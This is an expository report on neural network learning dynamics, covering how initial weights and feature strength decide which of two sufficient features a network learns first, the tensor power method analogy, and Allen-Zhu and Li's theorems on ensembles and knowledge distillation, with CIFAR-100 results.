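# Competition between features in early training: which signal a neural network learns first, and how its initial weights decide

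## What does it mean for features to compete inside a network?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction, such as the label "car". Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the predictions match a set of labelled examples. Often the examples contain more than one pattern that is enough to predict the labels. A photograph of a car usually shows wheels and headlights, for example, and a network could recognise cars by either. In such cases, networks frequently learn one pattern early and never learn the other. Two copies of the same network that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different patterns. Researchers describe this as competition between features. The term is loose, because the patterns interfere with each other only through the training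 procedure.

### The network and its training

Much of the theory concerns the two-layer network, which Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, call the simplest model in deep learning theory and one of the most popular. It takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = a1 σ(w1 · x) + a2 σ(w2 · x) + … + am σ(wm · x)

Each term in the sum is a neuron. A neuron has a weight vector w with d entries, and the inner product w · x (multiply entry by entry, then add up) measures how far the input x points in the same direction as w. The neuron then applies a nonlinear activation function σ to that number. The usual choice, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so a neuron outputs zero on inputs that point away from its weight vector. If σ were linear, the whole sum would be a linear function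 of x. The outer weight a sets how much the neuron contributes to the sum.

The car example comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. They give each class its own sum of this form, fix every outer weight at 1, and smooth the ReLU near zero, where it rises as a power of its input. Any of a class's m neurons can then learn any feature of that class. In this report, width means m, the number of neurons that could learn a given feature.

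Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy. The network's class scores are converted into probabilities, and the loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct label. Gradient descent finds the small change to the weights that would lower the average loss fastest, takes a short step in that direction, and repeats. The step length depends on a constant η, the learning rate.

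If all the neurons of a class started with the same weights, they would receive identical updates and stay identical, so practitioners draw each initial weight at random from a bell curve centred on zero. The typical size of these draws is the initialization scale. The random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, including the initial weights and the order of the data. Practitioners can reuse a seed to reproduce a run, or change it to get a different run on the same data.

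### Features as directions

In the theory, a feature is a fixed direction in input space, represented by a vector v of length 1. Let v1 stand for wheels and v2 for headlights. A car image is then

x = z1 v1 + z2 v2 + noise

where z1 and z2 say how prominently each feature appears, with zero for a feature that is out of view. The two directions are orthogonal, meaning that v1 · v2 = 0, so neither feature contains any of the other. In Allen-Zhu and Li's thought experiment 80% of the images in a class contain both of its features, 10% contain only the first and 10% only the second. A car seen head-on has no visible wheels, for instance. Images may also contain a faint trace of another class's features, as when headlights look a little like a cat's eyes.

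In real images, a wheel's position and lighting vary, so no single direction in pixel space captures it. Allen-Zhu and Li soften the assumption that each feature is a single direction by cutting the input into patches, with each feature occupying its own patches, and by pointing out that the "input" may also be the output of a network's earlier layers. A single direction for "wheel" is more plausible there. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2022) uses a similar model, in which each input is a combination of orthogonal patterns from a dictionary and the label depends on how many of the relevant patterns are present.

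There is some evidence that ordinary images contain several sufficient features. Allen-Zhu and Li took the channels in an intermediate layer of a trained image network and trained new networks on only some of them. For one wide network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, new networks trained on an eighth of the channels reached 80.1% accuracy, against 81.2% with all of them. For a narrower network, the same cut lowered accuracy by about seven points, so the redundancy has limits.

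The quantity to follow during training is a neuron's alignment with a feature, u = w · v. It matters because a neuron's response to a car image splits into

w · x = z1 (w · v1) + z2 (w · v2) + w · noise

A neuron therefore reacts to wheels exactly as far as its alignment with v1 allows. For a whole network, the alignment with a feature is the largest value over the neurons that could take it up, since a single well-aligned neuron is enough to detect the feature. (Some of the literature also uses "feature" for the output of a hidden neuron. Here it always means a pattern in the data.)

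### Why two sufficient features interfere

Consider one gradient step on one car image. With the outer weights fixed at 1, the step changes the weight vector of a car neuron by

change in w = η (1 − p) σ′(w · x) x

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. The update is a multiple of the input itself. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, derives the same fact for the layers of a deeper network and sums it up by saying that weights update to align with their input. Since x contains v1 and v2, each step adds a little of both directions to w. The noise differs from image to image and largely averages out, while the features recur, so the alignments grow.

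Features need not grow equally fast. A feature grows faster if it appears larger (a bigger z) or in more images, and its strength, A, is the rate constant that captures both effects. Growth also depends on the slope of the activation function, σ′. Where the function curves upwards, a neuron already aligned with a feature has a steeper slope on images that contain it, and so gains alignment faster. The growth equation makes this precise.

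Early in training, while every alignment is small, wheels and headlights hardly affect each other. If they appear in separate patches, each alignment grows as if the other feature were absent. Their updates are linked by a shared factor, 1 − p. With two classes and tiny weights, the network gives each label a probability of about one half, so 1 − p is about 0.5. Once the score for "car" leads by 5, p is 0.993 and 1 − p is 0.007, so the image contributes about 75 times less to the update. This happens whichever feature produced the lead, so if wheels did, the headlights in the same image also lose nearly all of their training signal.

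In the thought experiment, a network that learns the wheel feature first classifies 90% of the car images correctly, and these images then contribute almost nothing to further training. The remaining 10%, which show headlights but no wheels, still produce a gradient, but by Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis they are too few for the network to learn the headlight feature. The network instead memorises them from the noise unique to each image. It finishes with 100% accuracy on its training images and 90% on new ones. The loss of gradient from images the network already classifies correctly is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

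The second feature goes unlearned because little error is left for it to reduce by the time it might have grown large. Lack of room doesn't explain this, since two neurons per class, one pointing along each feature, would classify these data correctly, and the networks in the analysis have far more than two.

### Small and unequal alignments at the start

The initial weights partly determine which feature a network learns first. A random vector in many dimensions is almost orthogonal to any direction fixed in advance, but almost never exactly orthogonal. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives the typical size of the inner product between the two. If a random vector in d dimensions has length 1, the squares of its coordinates add up to 1. No coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. If the first axis lies along the feature v, the inner product with v is the first coordinate,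 and its typical size is 1/√d. For large d, the chance that its magnitude exceeds 3/√d is at most about 5%.

With d = 10,000, the typical inner product is 0.01, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.4 degrees. Changing the initialization scale multiplies the inner product but leaves the typical angle the same. If each weight has standard deviation s, the weight vector has length of about s√d, and its inner product with any feature has standard deviation s, which is still 1/√d of the length. Moniri and Hassani set the variance of each first-layer weight to 1/d, which makes the length about 1 and the typical inner product 1/√d.

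Every neuron starts with a slight positive or negative alignment with wheels and another with headlights. If the features are orthogonal and the weights are drawn from a bell curve, the two alignments are independent draws of the same typical size. Even so, in about three neurons out of five, one is at least twice the other in absolute size. The gap is narrower for a network as a whole, though still present, because the largest of m draws varies less from one seed to the next than a single draw does. All these alignments are tiny, so at the start the network detects neither wheels nor headlights in any useful sense.

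### Two training regimes

Whether such small differences matter depends on how far the weights move. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) show two regimes with one small network. They reproduced an earlier experiment in which 200 ReLU neurons with two-dimensional inputs learn to imitate a target function built from three ReLU neurons, and changed only a constant that multiplies the output. With the constant at 30, the loss fell although the weight vectors hardly moved. With the constant at 0.1, the weight vectors grew substantially and clustered around the three directions in the target.

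In the first case, the lazy regime, each weight changes so little that the network behaves as a linear function of its weights, and training in effect reweights a fixed set of random detectors from the initial draw. The random-features model is the extreme version, which freezes the first layer and trains only the outer weights. In such a model no neuron turns towards wheels, so a neuron's initial lean never grows. Fixed detectors can also require a much larger model. Shi and colleagues prove that on some of their data any linear model on features chosen in advance needs a size exponential in the number of relevant patterns, whereas a network that learns its features needs only polynomial size.

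The other case is the rich or feature-learning regime, in which neurons turn towards features. Theorists still disagree about what counts as feature learning, but according to Simon and colleagues, they all agree that the hidden neurons' outputs on a given input must at least change during training. Small initial weights and a small output multiplier both favour this regime. Karkada shows that very wide networks must start with a small output to enter it. Intuitively, a network whose output starts near zero has to change its weights a lot, relative to their size, before it can fit anything.

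In *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, Xu and Ziyin (2024) exactly solve a two-layer linear network trained on data along a single direction. The feature-learning and lazy regimes both appear in one formula, in which the square of the learning speed is the sum of two terms. The first grows with the correlation between inputs and labels and accounts for feature learning. The second depends only on the inputs and the initial weights, and the network is lazy when this term dominates.

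Initial weights can still matter in the rich regime, because the data can determine which directions are available without determining how the neurons divide them up. In *When Representations Align*, van Rossem and Saxe (2024) find that large initial weights leave a network's internal representation dependent on the random draw, while small ones lead to a representation that depends on the structure of the inputs and labels. Although this suggests that small weights remove the effect of the random draw, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) prove a case where some of it remains, in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*. From small weights, every neuron ends up close to one of two directions fixed by the data, but its share of the final output is nearly proportional to the square of a quantity that combines its initial size and its initial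 alignment. A neuron that starts with twice as much of this quantity as another in the same group ends with about four times the share.

The competition studied here belongs to the rich regime. Features can also lose training signal in the lazy regime, where *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves its main theorem, but in that theorem the strengths of the features decide which one loses signal. A neuron that initially leans towards headlights can grow into a headlight detector only if its weights can change direction. Practical networks mostly allow this. Shi and colleagues note that they are usually not wide enough to be lazy and that their weights often move far from their initial values. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a narrower task, may be an exception, since Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that it comes close to the lazy regime.

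Two quantities could decide which feature such a network learns first. One is the feature's strength, which comes from the data and is therefore the same for every network trained on it. If most of the photographs show cars from the side, for example, wheels are larger and more frequent than headlights. The other is initial alignment, which depends on the seed and so varies between runs. When two features are equally strong, the seed decides the order, and in Allen-Zhu and Li's symmetric example each feature is learned first with probability one half. They also prove that the initial weights can still change the order when one feature is consistently more prominent than the other. The weaker feature then needs a larger initial alignment than the stronger one, and how much larger depends on how alignment grows.

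## Why can a small initial difference decide which feature is learned?

Where the activation function curves upwards near zero, a neuron's alignment with a feature grows faster the more aligned it already is. How steeply the growth rate rises with alignment determines whether one feature's small initial lead stays small or grows enough to decide which feature the neuron learns.

### The growth law

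The derivation starts from the update for one car image, with the outer weight fixed at 1:

change in w = η (1 − p) σ′(w · x) x

Taking the inner product of both sides with a feature v gives the change in the alignment u = w · v. To simplify it, assume that each feature occupies its own patch of the image and that the noise is negligible. On a patch that shows a wheel at size z, w · x is then z u and x · v is z, so

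change in u = η (1 − p) σ′(z u) z

The assumption of separate patches matters because if wheels and headlights always shared a patch, the slope σ′ would depend on both alignments, and the neuron would turn towards a mixture of the two features instead of towards just one. In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) get this separation by studying networks that receive two kinds of input, such as an image and a text, with separate neurons for each. They also assume that the noise is far smaller than the initial alignments.

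Next, assume that the activation is σ(s) = s^q for small positive s and zero for negative s. Its slope is q s^(q−1), which gives

change in u = η (1 − p) q z^q u^(q−1)

Allen-Zhu and Li's smoothed ReLU has this shape, up to a constant, below a small threshold and is a straight line above it. They mainly use q = 4. A neuron with a negative alignment has zero slope on the feature's patches, so these patches don't change its weights.

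The last step is to average over the training set. While the network's output is near zero, it gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K, so 1 − p is nearly constant. Assume also that images of other classes contain too little of the feature to matter, and that the learning rate is small enough for the steps to trace a smooth curve. With time measured in units of 1/η steps, the growth law is

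u′ = A u^(q−1), where A = q (1 − 1/K) × (average of z^q)

The average includes all training images, and those outside the class count as zero. Huang and colleagues define strength the same way, apart from constants.

A depends much more strongly on a feature's size than on its frequency. With q = 4, doubling the number of images that show wheels doubles the strength of the wheel feature, while doubling the size of the wheels in the images multiplies that strength by 16.

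The factor 1 − p need not stay exactly constant. If it shrinks equally for both features, it slows the growth of both and leaves their order unchanged. The assumption that the alignments are still below the activation's threshold matters more, because the growth law no longer holds above it.

### Growth order 3 and above

For q of at least 3, the growth law makes the quantity 1/u^(q−2) fall at the constant rate (q − 2) A. Solving for u gives

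u(t) = u(0) [1 − (q − 2) A u(0)^(q−2) t]^(−1/(q−2))

The bracket reaches zero, and the formula gives an infinite alignment, at time

T = 1 / ((q − 2) A u(0)^(q−2))

In a real network, the alignment stays finite because the activation becomes linear and the training error shrinks. T is still a good estimate of when the alignment becomes large, because the alignment stays small for nearly all of that time. With q = 4, it takes 75% of T to double and 99% of T to reach ten times its initial value.

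Huang and colleagues find that the first stage of training takes on the order of K / (η σ0^(q−2)) steps, where σ0 is the initialization scale. The formula for T gives the same order, because initial alignments are about σ0, A is of order 1/K (only one image in K belongs to the class), and dividing by η converts time into steps.

The feature with the larger value of A u(0)^(q−2) has the smaller T and becomes large first. Taking the root of order q − 2 turns this quantity into the score,

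s = u(0) A^(1/(q−2))

The score obeys the equation s′ = s^(q−1), which no longer contains A, so every feature's score follows the same curve. Features differ only in where they start on that curve, and the one that starts with the larger score stays ahead.

A weaker feature can win if its lead in initial alignment exceeds the strength ratio, kappa = (A of the stronger / A of the weaker)^(1/(q−2)). A feature with half the strength needs more than 1.41 times the stronger feature's initial alignment when q = 4, and more than 2 times when q = 3. A feature that appears at the same size in half as many images has half the strength, so it needs the same lead. One that appears at half the size in the same number of images needs more than 4 times the alignment when q = 4, and more than 8 times when q = 3.

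The solution also shows how far the loser has grown when the winner becomes large. Let r be the ratio of the scores, loser over winner, raised to the power q − 2. This equals the winner's T divided by the loser's, so the loser's bracket has fallen to 1 − r at that moment and its alignment has grown by a factor of

(1 − r)^(−1/(q−2))

Suppose the two features are equally strong and one starts with a 10% lead. For q = 4, r is (1/1.1)², or 0.826, and the loser has grown about 2.4-fold. For q = 3, r is 0.909 and the loser has grown 11-fold. Neither factor depends on the size of the initial alignments, so the loser is still within a small multiple of its starting alignment whether the winner has grown a hundredfold or a millionfold by then.

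The table follows two such alignments for q = 4 and A = 1.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader / follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0100 | 1.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.0153 | 0.0129 | 1.19 |
| 3,000 | 0.0210 | 0.0158 | 1.33 |
| 4,000 | 0.0615 | 0.0224 | 2.75 |
| 4,100 | 0.125 | 0.0236 | 5.3 |
| 4,131.7 | 0.97 | 0.0240 | 40 |

For most of this period, the two alignments are small and similar. Almost all of the gap between them opens in the last few percent of the period, although their starting values determined the outcome.

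Both features become large together only if their scores are almost exactly equal. In the same example, a lead of 0.015% leaves the follower at half the leader's size when the leader reaches 1. Smaller initial weights make such near-ties even rarer, but they lengthen training. With q = 4, shrinking all the weights a thousandfold makes T a million times longer.

### Growth order 2

With q = 2 the growth law is u′ = A u, and its solution is exponential:

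u(t) = u(0) e^(A t)

A feature with initial alignment u(0) and strength A takes time ln(1/u(0)) / A to reach size 1. Initial alignment now affects this time only through a logarithm, while strength still divides the whole expression. If two features are equally strong and one starts 10% larger, it stays 10% larger. The other is at 0.91 when the larger one reaches 1, so the network learns both at almost the same time.

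Unequal strengths have a much larger effect. Suppose the stronger feature starts at 10^−6 and the other has half its strength. For both to reach size 1 at the same time, the logarithm of the weaker feature's starting size must be half that of the stronger feature's, so the weaker feature must start at 10^−3, a thousand times larger. If the stronger feature started at 10^−2, the weaker one would have to start ten times larger, and if it started at 10^−12, a million times larger.

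As the initialization scale shrinks, the lead that the weaker feature needs keeps growing, while the lead it is likely to get from a random draw stays the same. In the limit of small weights, the network therefore learns the stronger feature. When q is at least 3, however, the required lead doesn't depend on the scale, as the next table shows for a feature half as strong as its competitor.

| Growth order | Lead needed if the stronger starts at 10^−2 | Lead needed if the stronger starts at 10^−6 |
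|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

When the strengths are close, the limit may be a good approximation only for very small starting values. If one feature is 10% stronger and both start at 10^−2, the weaker one has reached 0.66 when the stronger reaches 1. If both start at 10^−6, the weaker one has reached 0.28, and if both start at 10^−12, it has reached 0.08. At ordinary initialization scales, a network with q = 2 could therefore learn two features of similar strength nearly together.

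The growth order q therefore determines whether chance or strength decides which feature is learned. At q of 3 or more, the random initial weights can overcome a moderate difference in strength, however small the weights are. At q = 2, they can do so only if they are not too small. The formula for kappa is consistent with this, because its exponent, 1/(q − 2), grows without limit as q falls towards 2. If q can be fractional, a feature of half the strength needs an initial lead of about a thousand times at q = 2.1.

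Whether an initial lead widens therefore depends heavily on the activation function. An ordinary ReLU has a constant slope for positive inputs, so with fixed outer weights, the growth law for a positively aligned neuron is u′ = A, and an initial lead never widens. When a ReLU network trains both layers from small weights, growth is exponential, as in the case q = 2.

Huang and colleagues defend the smoothed ReLU because it is linear for large inputs, suppresses small ones and has a continuous gradient. They also cite experiments in which networks with polynomial activations performed as well as ReLU networks. These are good reasons to study the smoothed function, but similar accuracy does not imply that the same process determines which feature an ordinary ReLU network learns.

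### The tensor power method

The proofs for q of at least 3 borrow from an older algorithm for taking apart arrays of numbers. A tensor of order 3 is a cube of numbers, in the way that a matrix is a square of them. Some tensors are sums of simple components, each built from one direction v_i and a weight λ_i. The tensor power method recovers these directions. It starts from a vector θ, often a random one, and repeatedly replaces it by

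λ1 (v1 · θ)² v1 + λ2 (v2 · θ)² v2 + …

rescaling the result to length 1 each time. The square means that a direction already prominent in θ becomes more prominent at every step.

*Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) shows that, for orthogonal directions, the method converges to the direction with the largest initial value of |λ_i (v_i · θ)|, provided that no other direction ties with it. With λ_i as the strength and v_i · θ as the initial alignment, this is the score for q = 3 except for the absolute value. The absolute value appears because squaring removes the sign, whereas a neuron with a negative alignment does not move.

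If c_i is the initial alignment with v_i, the coefficient of v_i after t steps, before rescaling, is λ_i^(2^t − 1) c_i^(2^t). *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) also derives this formula. Multiplying the coefficient by λ_i gives (λ_i c_i)^(2^t), so the ratio between two scores squares at every step. A 10% lead becomes 21% after one step, a factor of 4.6 after four and a factor of about 200,000 after seven.

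The matrix version of the algorithm multiplies θ by a matrix instead, so each coefficient is multiplied by λ_i at every step and equals λ_i^t c_i after t steps. The initial alignment c_i stays a constant factor, and the direction with the largest λ_i eventually dominates unless its initial alignment is exactly zero. *A Tensor-EM Method for Large-Scale Latent Class Analysis with Binary Responses* (2021) attributes the matrix method's slower convergence to its step being linear, while the tensor step is quadratic. Neural networks with q = 2 and q = 3 differ in the same way.

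Gradient descent adds a small multiple of u^(q−1) to the current alignment, whereas the tensor method replaces the alignment. A network therefore spends a long time near its starting point, while the tensor method needs only a handful of steps. The score is the same in both, and Huang and colleagues extend the argument to gradient descent with a lemma they call the tensor power bound.

The lemma compares two positive sequences, x and y. At each step t, x gains at least η A_t x^(q−1) and y gains at most η M A_t y^(q−1), where M is a constant. If x starts ahead by a factor of M^(1/(q−2)), plus a small margin, then y is still at the level of the starting values, up to logarithmic factors, when x reaches a constant size. The rate A_t may vary from step to step, so the result doesn't require 1 − p to be exactly constant.

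The margin and the logarithmic factors are consistent with the formula for the loser's growth. If the margin shrinks like one over a power of a logarithm, 1 − r shrinks at the same rate, and the loser grows by a factor that is some power of a logarithm. In a large problem, this is still much less than the winner's growth.

Competition between directions is simpler when they are orthogonal, because the growth of one alignment doesn't disturb another. It is more complicated when a tensor has more components than dimensions, because the directions must overlap. *Analyzing Tensor Power Method Dynamics in Overcomplete Regime* (2014) proves fast convergence for many such tensors of order 3, in O(log log d) steps for dimension d, but only if the starting vector is already sufficiently correlated with one component.

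A purely random start can be much slower. *Lower Bounds for the Convergence of Tensor Power Iteration* (2022) proves that for random tensors of even order in this regime, the number of steps needed grows as a power of the dimension, refuting a conjecture that a logarithmic number would be enough. These results concern the tensor algorithm, not neural networks, but they suggest that when data has far more features than dimensions, a small lead in initial alignment may not determine the outcome as reliably.

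### Why the best-aligned neuron counts

The calculation so far uses one neuron per feature, but any of a network's m neurons could learn each feature. While the output is near zero, the neurons barely affect one another, and each follows the growth law from its own initial alignment. For a given feature, the neuron with the highest initial alignment becomes large first, so the whole network's score for that feature should use that neuron's initial alignment.

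The average alignment does not help predict which feature is learned first, because it is close to zero for every feature. About half of the neurons start with a negative alignment and do not move. Typical positive alignments also matter little. Among 100 neurons, the best initial alignment is usually about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the draws. With q = 4, the neuron with this alignment becomes large in about one sixth of the time needed by a neuron that starts at one standard deviation. In that time, the second neuron's alignment grows by only about 9%.

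With q = 2, both neurons would grow by the same factor, so the second neuron's alignment would stay at 40% of the best neuron's. Many neurons would then help learn the feature, and a single neuron's lead would matter much less.

In their proof, Allen-Zhu and Li list, for each class, the neurons whose initial alignment with either feature is within a small margin of the best. With high probability, the list contains at most about log⁵ k neurons, where k is the number of classes, even if the network has many more. They prove that neurons outside the list learn nothing useful for that class. They then compare the best initial alignment with each feature, adjusting for the features' relative strength raised to the power 1/(q − 2).

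This comparison involves the extremes of two sets of random draws. How often it favours the weaker feature depends on width as well as kappa.

### Lucky neurons

Earlier the same year, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved in *Feature Purification* that neurons with slightly unusual initial weights learn particular features. They were studying adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that cause a network to misclassify them. To explain these, they first had to work out how ordinary training changes the neurons.

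The data have d orthogonal features, and each input contains only a small fraction of them. Each feature in an input counts towards one of two classes, and the label is the sign of the sum. The network has two layers, with somewhat more than d neurons and fixed outer weights. Each neuron outputs zero until its input exceeds a threshold, called the bias.

The proof classifies neurons by the square of their initial alignment with each feature. For most neurons, even the largest squared alignment is at most 2 σ0² log d. A small share, the "surely lucky" neurons, have exactly one squared alignment above 2.02 σ0² log d and all the others below 2.01 σ0² log d. The two thresholds differ by only about 0.25% in alignment before squaring, but for large d this is enough for a lucky neuron's alignment with its one feature to outgrow all its others until it dominates.

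The activation function here is a ReLU rather than a power, so the growth law u′ = A u^(q−1) does not apply directly. Allen-Zhu and Li instead raise the bias by a fixed amount at each step of early training. A neuron keeps responding to a feature only if its alignment keeps pace with the rising bias, which favours larger alignments much as a curved activation would. They justify the schedule by noting that neurons in practical image networks also become active on fewer inputs as training proceeds, and that their analysis extends to trained biases under heavier noise. The theorem still assumes this schedule, so it doesn't establish that a ReLU network without it would behave this way.

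The selection happens while accuracy is still about 50%, before the network has learned to classify anything. The lucky neurons pull ahead during this period, and each keeps its feature for the rest of training. In the final network, every neuron has large components along only a constant number of features, and the initial weights alone determine which ones. At least a constant multiple of d neurons have a large component along exactly one feature.

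The final weight vectors are still almost completely different from the initial ones overall. This is compatible with the selection result because the alignment that decides which feature a neuron learns is only one of the d components of its initial weight vector. Comparing a neuron's whole weight vector before and after training could therefore miss the influence of the initial weights entirely.

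In this setting, features compete for individual neurons, but the network still learns all of them because, with slightly more than d neurons, every feature has at least one surely lucky neuron. Learning every feature also helps the network predict the labels, since each one carries its own part of the information about the class.

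## What has been proved for data with two sufficient features per class?

In *Feature Purification*, the label depends on every feature. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a network learns only one feature for nearly every class in a model of image data where one feature is enough to identify a class. They wanted to explain why ensembles work. An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks and is usually more accurate than each of them, even if they share an architecture and training set and differ only in their random seeds. The networks each classify every training image correctly and are almost equally accurate on new images, so if averaging them still helps, they must have learned different things.

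### The data and the network

The data have k classes with two features each, and all 2k features are orthogonal. Each input has k² patches. Each feature of the input's class occupies a few patches of its own, and a small random selection of features from other classes also appears. The remaining patches contain only noise and slight traces of features.

Most inputs are multi-view examples, which show both features of their class at full size, meaning that the sizes z on each feature's patches add up to between 1 and some constant. For features of other classes, the sizes add up to at most 0.4. The remaining fraction μ of inputs are single-view examples, which show one of the class's two features, chosen with equal probability, at full size and the other at only about k^−0.01.

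The traces make the task too hard for a linear classifier. Each trace is at most k^−1.5, but over k² patches they can add up to √k, far more than the class's own features contribute. The smoothed ReLU avoids this problem by suppressing small inputs.

For class i, the network computes

F_i(X) = the sum of σ(w · x_p) over the class's m neurons and all patches p

The network is convolutional in that each neuron applies the same weight vector w to every patch. The initial weights come from a bell curve with variance 1/k, and m lies between a power of log k and k. Gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, so the initial weights are the only random choice in a training run.

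### One feature for nearly every class

Theorem 1 states that, with enough classes and a small enough learning rate, the trained network classifies every training example correctly, but its error on new examples is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. The probability that this fails shrinks faster than any power of 1/k.

Nearly all errors are on single-view examples whose large feature is the one the network didn't learn. These make up half of the single-view examples whichever feature the network learned, because the two features are equally likely to be the large one. Different seeds therefore give almost the same accuracy even though the networks learn different features. Accuracy was similarly consistent in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with real networks on CIFAR-100, where its standard deviation across seeds was 0.16 to 0.43 percentage points, depending on the architecture.

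The proof begins with a set of (class, feature) pairs that depends only on the training data and the initial weights. For class i, let Λ1 and Λ2 be the network's initial alignments with the two features. Let S1 and S2 be the averages of z^q for these features over the multi-view training examples, which equal their strengths up to a shared constant. Feature 1 of class i belongs to the set if

Λ1 ≥ Λ2 × (S2 / S1)^(1/(q−2)) × (1 + 1/log² m)

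Apart from the last factor, this is the comparison of scores that follows from the growth law. The last factor is a safety margin of about 2% for m = 1,000. At most one feature of each class can be in the set, and neither is if their scores are within the margin of each other. The probability of such a near-tie is at most about 1/log m, and the share of classes with one goes slowly to zero as m grows.

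Allen-Zhu and Li then prove that if one feature of a class is in the set, the network never learns the other. They use induction over training steps to show that several properties hold throughout training. One is that a neuron's response to a multi-view example comes almost entirely from its alignments with its own class's two features. Another is that every neuron's response to the losing feature stays at the level of the initial weights, up to logarithmic factors.

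In the first stage of training, the network learns one feature of each class. This takes on the order of k²/η steps when q = 4. After that, most of the gradient comes from single-view examples in which the learned feature is weak and the unlearned feature is strong.

The network learns these examples by memorising their noise. Suppose it has learned wheels, and a training image shows large headlights and a faint wheel. The wheel neuron responds weakly to the faint wheel, but much more strongly than any neuron responds to the headlights, because alignments with headlights are still near their tiny initial values. The activation's slope is therefore much steeper for the wheel neuron, so it receives most of the update. The update also adds some of the noise in the wheel's patch to the neuron's weights. Noise from different images is almost orthogonal in high dimensions, so this raises the neuron's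 response to that image and to hardly any other. Eventually the network classifies the image correctly, but the memorised noise does not help it classify new images.

This argument works only if there are few single-view examples. With the parameters in the main theorem, the training set contains about k^1.2 of them, or k^0.2 per class.

The theorem is asymptotic, and its parameters look odd for realistic numbers of classes. With k = 100, as in CIFAR-100, k^−0.01 is 0.95, so the feature meant to be faint would be almost full size. The appendix allows smaller values, such as k^−0.2, which is 0.40 for 100 classes. Allen-Zhu and Li say the theorem can be adapted to a fixed small number of classes by giving each class more features, of which each network learns a subset. The theorem is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular error rate on a real dataset.

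### Why the weaker feature can still win

The theorem allows the two features to differ in strength. Suppose wheels are 1.2 times as large as headlights in every multi-view example. With q = 4, the wheel feature is 1.2⁴, or 2.07, times as strong, and kappa is the square root of this, 1.44. Headlights win if the network's initial alignment with them is more than 1.44 times its alignment with wheels, plus the small margin. This can happen because each alignment is the largest of m random draws, and one maximum can exceed the other by this factor.

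Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the weaker feature wins with probability at least 1/m^c for some constant c > 0. The proof requires the ratio of the two strengths to stay below a constant as k grows, which the limits on feature size in multi-view examples guarantee.

Kernel methods, by contrast, learn a linear function of fixed features. With the usual penalty on large weights, their loss has a single minimum, so the seed does not affect the final result. In the two-layer network, many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and the seed determines which one training reaches.

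### How ensembles and distillation recover the missing features

If each network misses one feature per class, but different networks miss different ones, averaging their outputs can cover both features. By Theorem 2, an ensemble has an error of at most 0.001μ on new examples, and the number of networks it needs is only a power of log k.

A network that hasn't learned headlights gives only small outputs when it receives a car image with large headlights and a faint wheel. Its highest output may be for the wrong class, but only by a small margin, so the networks that have learned headlights determine the average. Suppose the two features are equally strong and one network that has learned the feature is enough to correct the others. The probability that all L networks miss a given feature is 1/2^L, so the expected error is μ/2^L. This is 0.5μ for one network, 0.25μ for two and about 0.001μ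 for ten.

Theorem 2 requires the number of neurons m to be a power of log k, whereas Theorem 1 allows up to k. The condition is stricter because the guaranteed probability that a weaker feature wins falls as a power of m. An ensemble of very wide networks might therefore need far more members before one of them learned the weaker feature.

Knowledge distillation can transfer what an ensemble has learned to a single network by training a new network (the student) to match the probabilities that a trained network or ensemble (the teacher) assigns to every class, usually alongside the true labels. These probabilities contain more information than the label alone. If a car's headlights look a little like a cat's eyes, an ensemble that has learned the "cat's eyes" feature will give an image of the car a small probability of being a cat. A student that recognises cats only by their ears can't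 reproduce this probability, so images of other classes still give it a training signal for cat's eyes, even if it already classifies every training image correctly. By Theorem 3, the student reaches the same error bound as the ensemble, 0.001μ.

In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network with the same architecture as the student. Allen-Zhu and Li train two networks from different seeds, then train one of them further to match the other. This student keeps its own features and also learns its teacher's. For equally strong features, the two networks together cover about 1.5k of the 2k features, and Theorem 4 gives an error of at most 0.26μ, essentially that of a two-network ensemble.

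The benefit shrinks if one feature usually wins. If the weaker feature wins with probability p, both networks learn the same feature of a class with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the expected error is μ/2 times that probability. For p = 0.1, the error is 0.41μ, not much lower than the 0.5μ of a single network.

### Results on CIFAR

Allen-Zhu and Li compared these methods on CIFAR-100 with residual networks (ResNets), a standard architecture for image classification. They also trained linearised networks, which stay in the lazy regime by construction. The table shows percentage accuracy on new images.

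| Method | ResNet-34 | ResNet-28-10 (wider) | Linearised ResNet-10-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 71.66 | 81.51 | 31.90 |
| Ensemble of ten | 76.85 | 84.69 | 38.32 |
| Sum of networks trained directly | 68.88 | 81.83 | 41.47 |
| Distilled from the ensemble | 73.74 | 83.81 | 31.38 |
| Self-distilled | 73.14 | 83.56 | 27.64 |

The directly trained sum adds up the same kind of networks as the ensemble but trains them together as one large network. If the ensemble benefited only from its size, the sum should do at least as well. For ResNet-34, the sum was eight points worse than the ensemble and worse than a single network. For the wider ResNet, where memory limited the sum to four networks, it was only 0.3 points better than a single network. Gradient starvation would explain this, because all the networks in the sum share the factor 1 − p, whereas networks trained separately each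 have their own.

For the linearised networks, by contrast, training the sum of the networks directly beat the ensemble, and distillation gave no benefit. This fits the view that a lazy network only reweights fixed detectors. An ensemble provides more detectors, joint training uses them better, and a single student can't acquire the ones it lacks.

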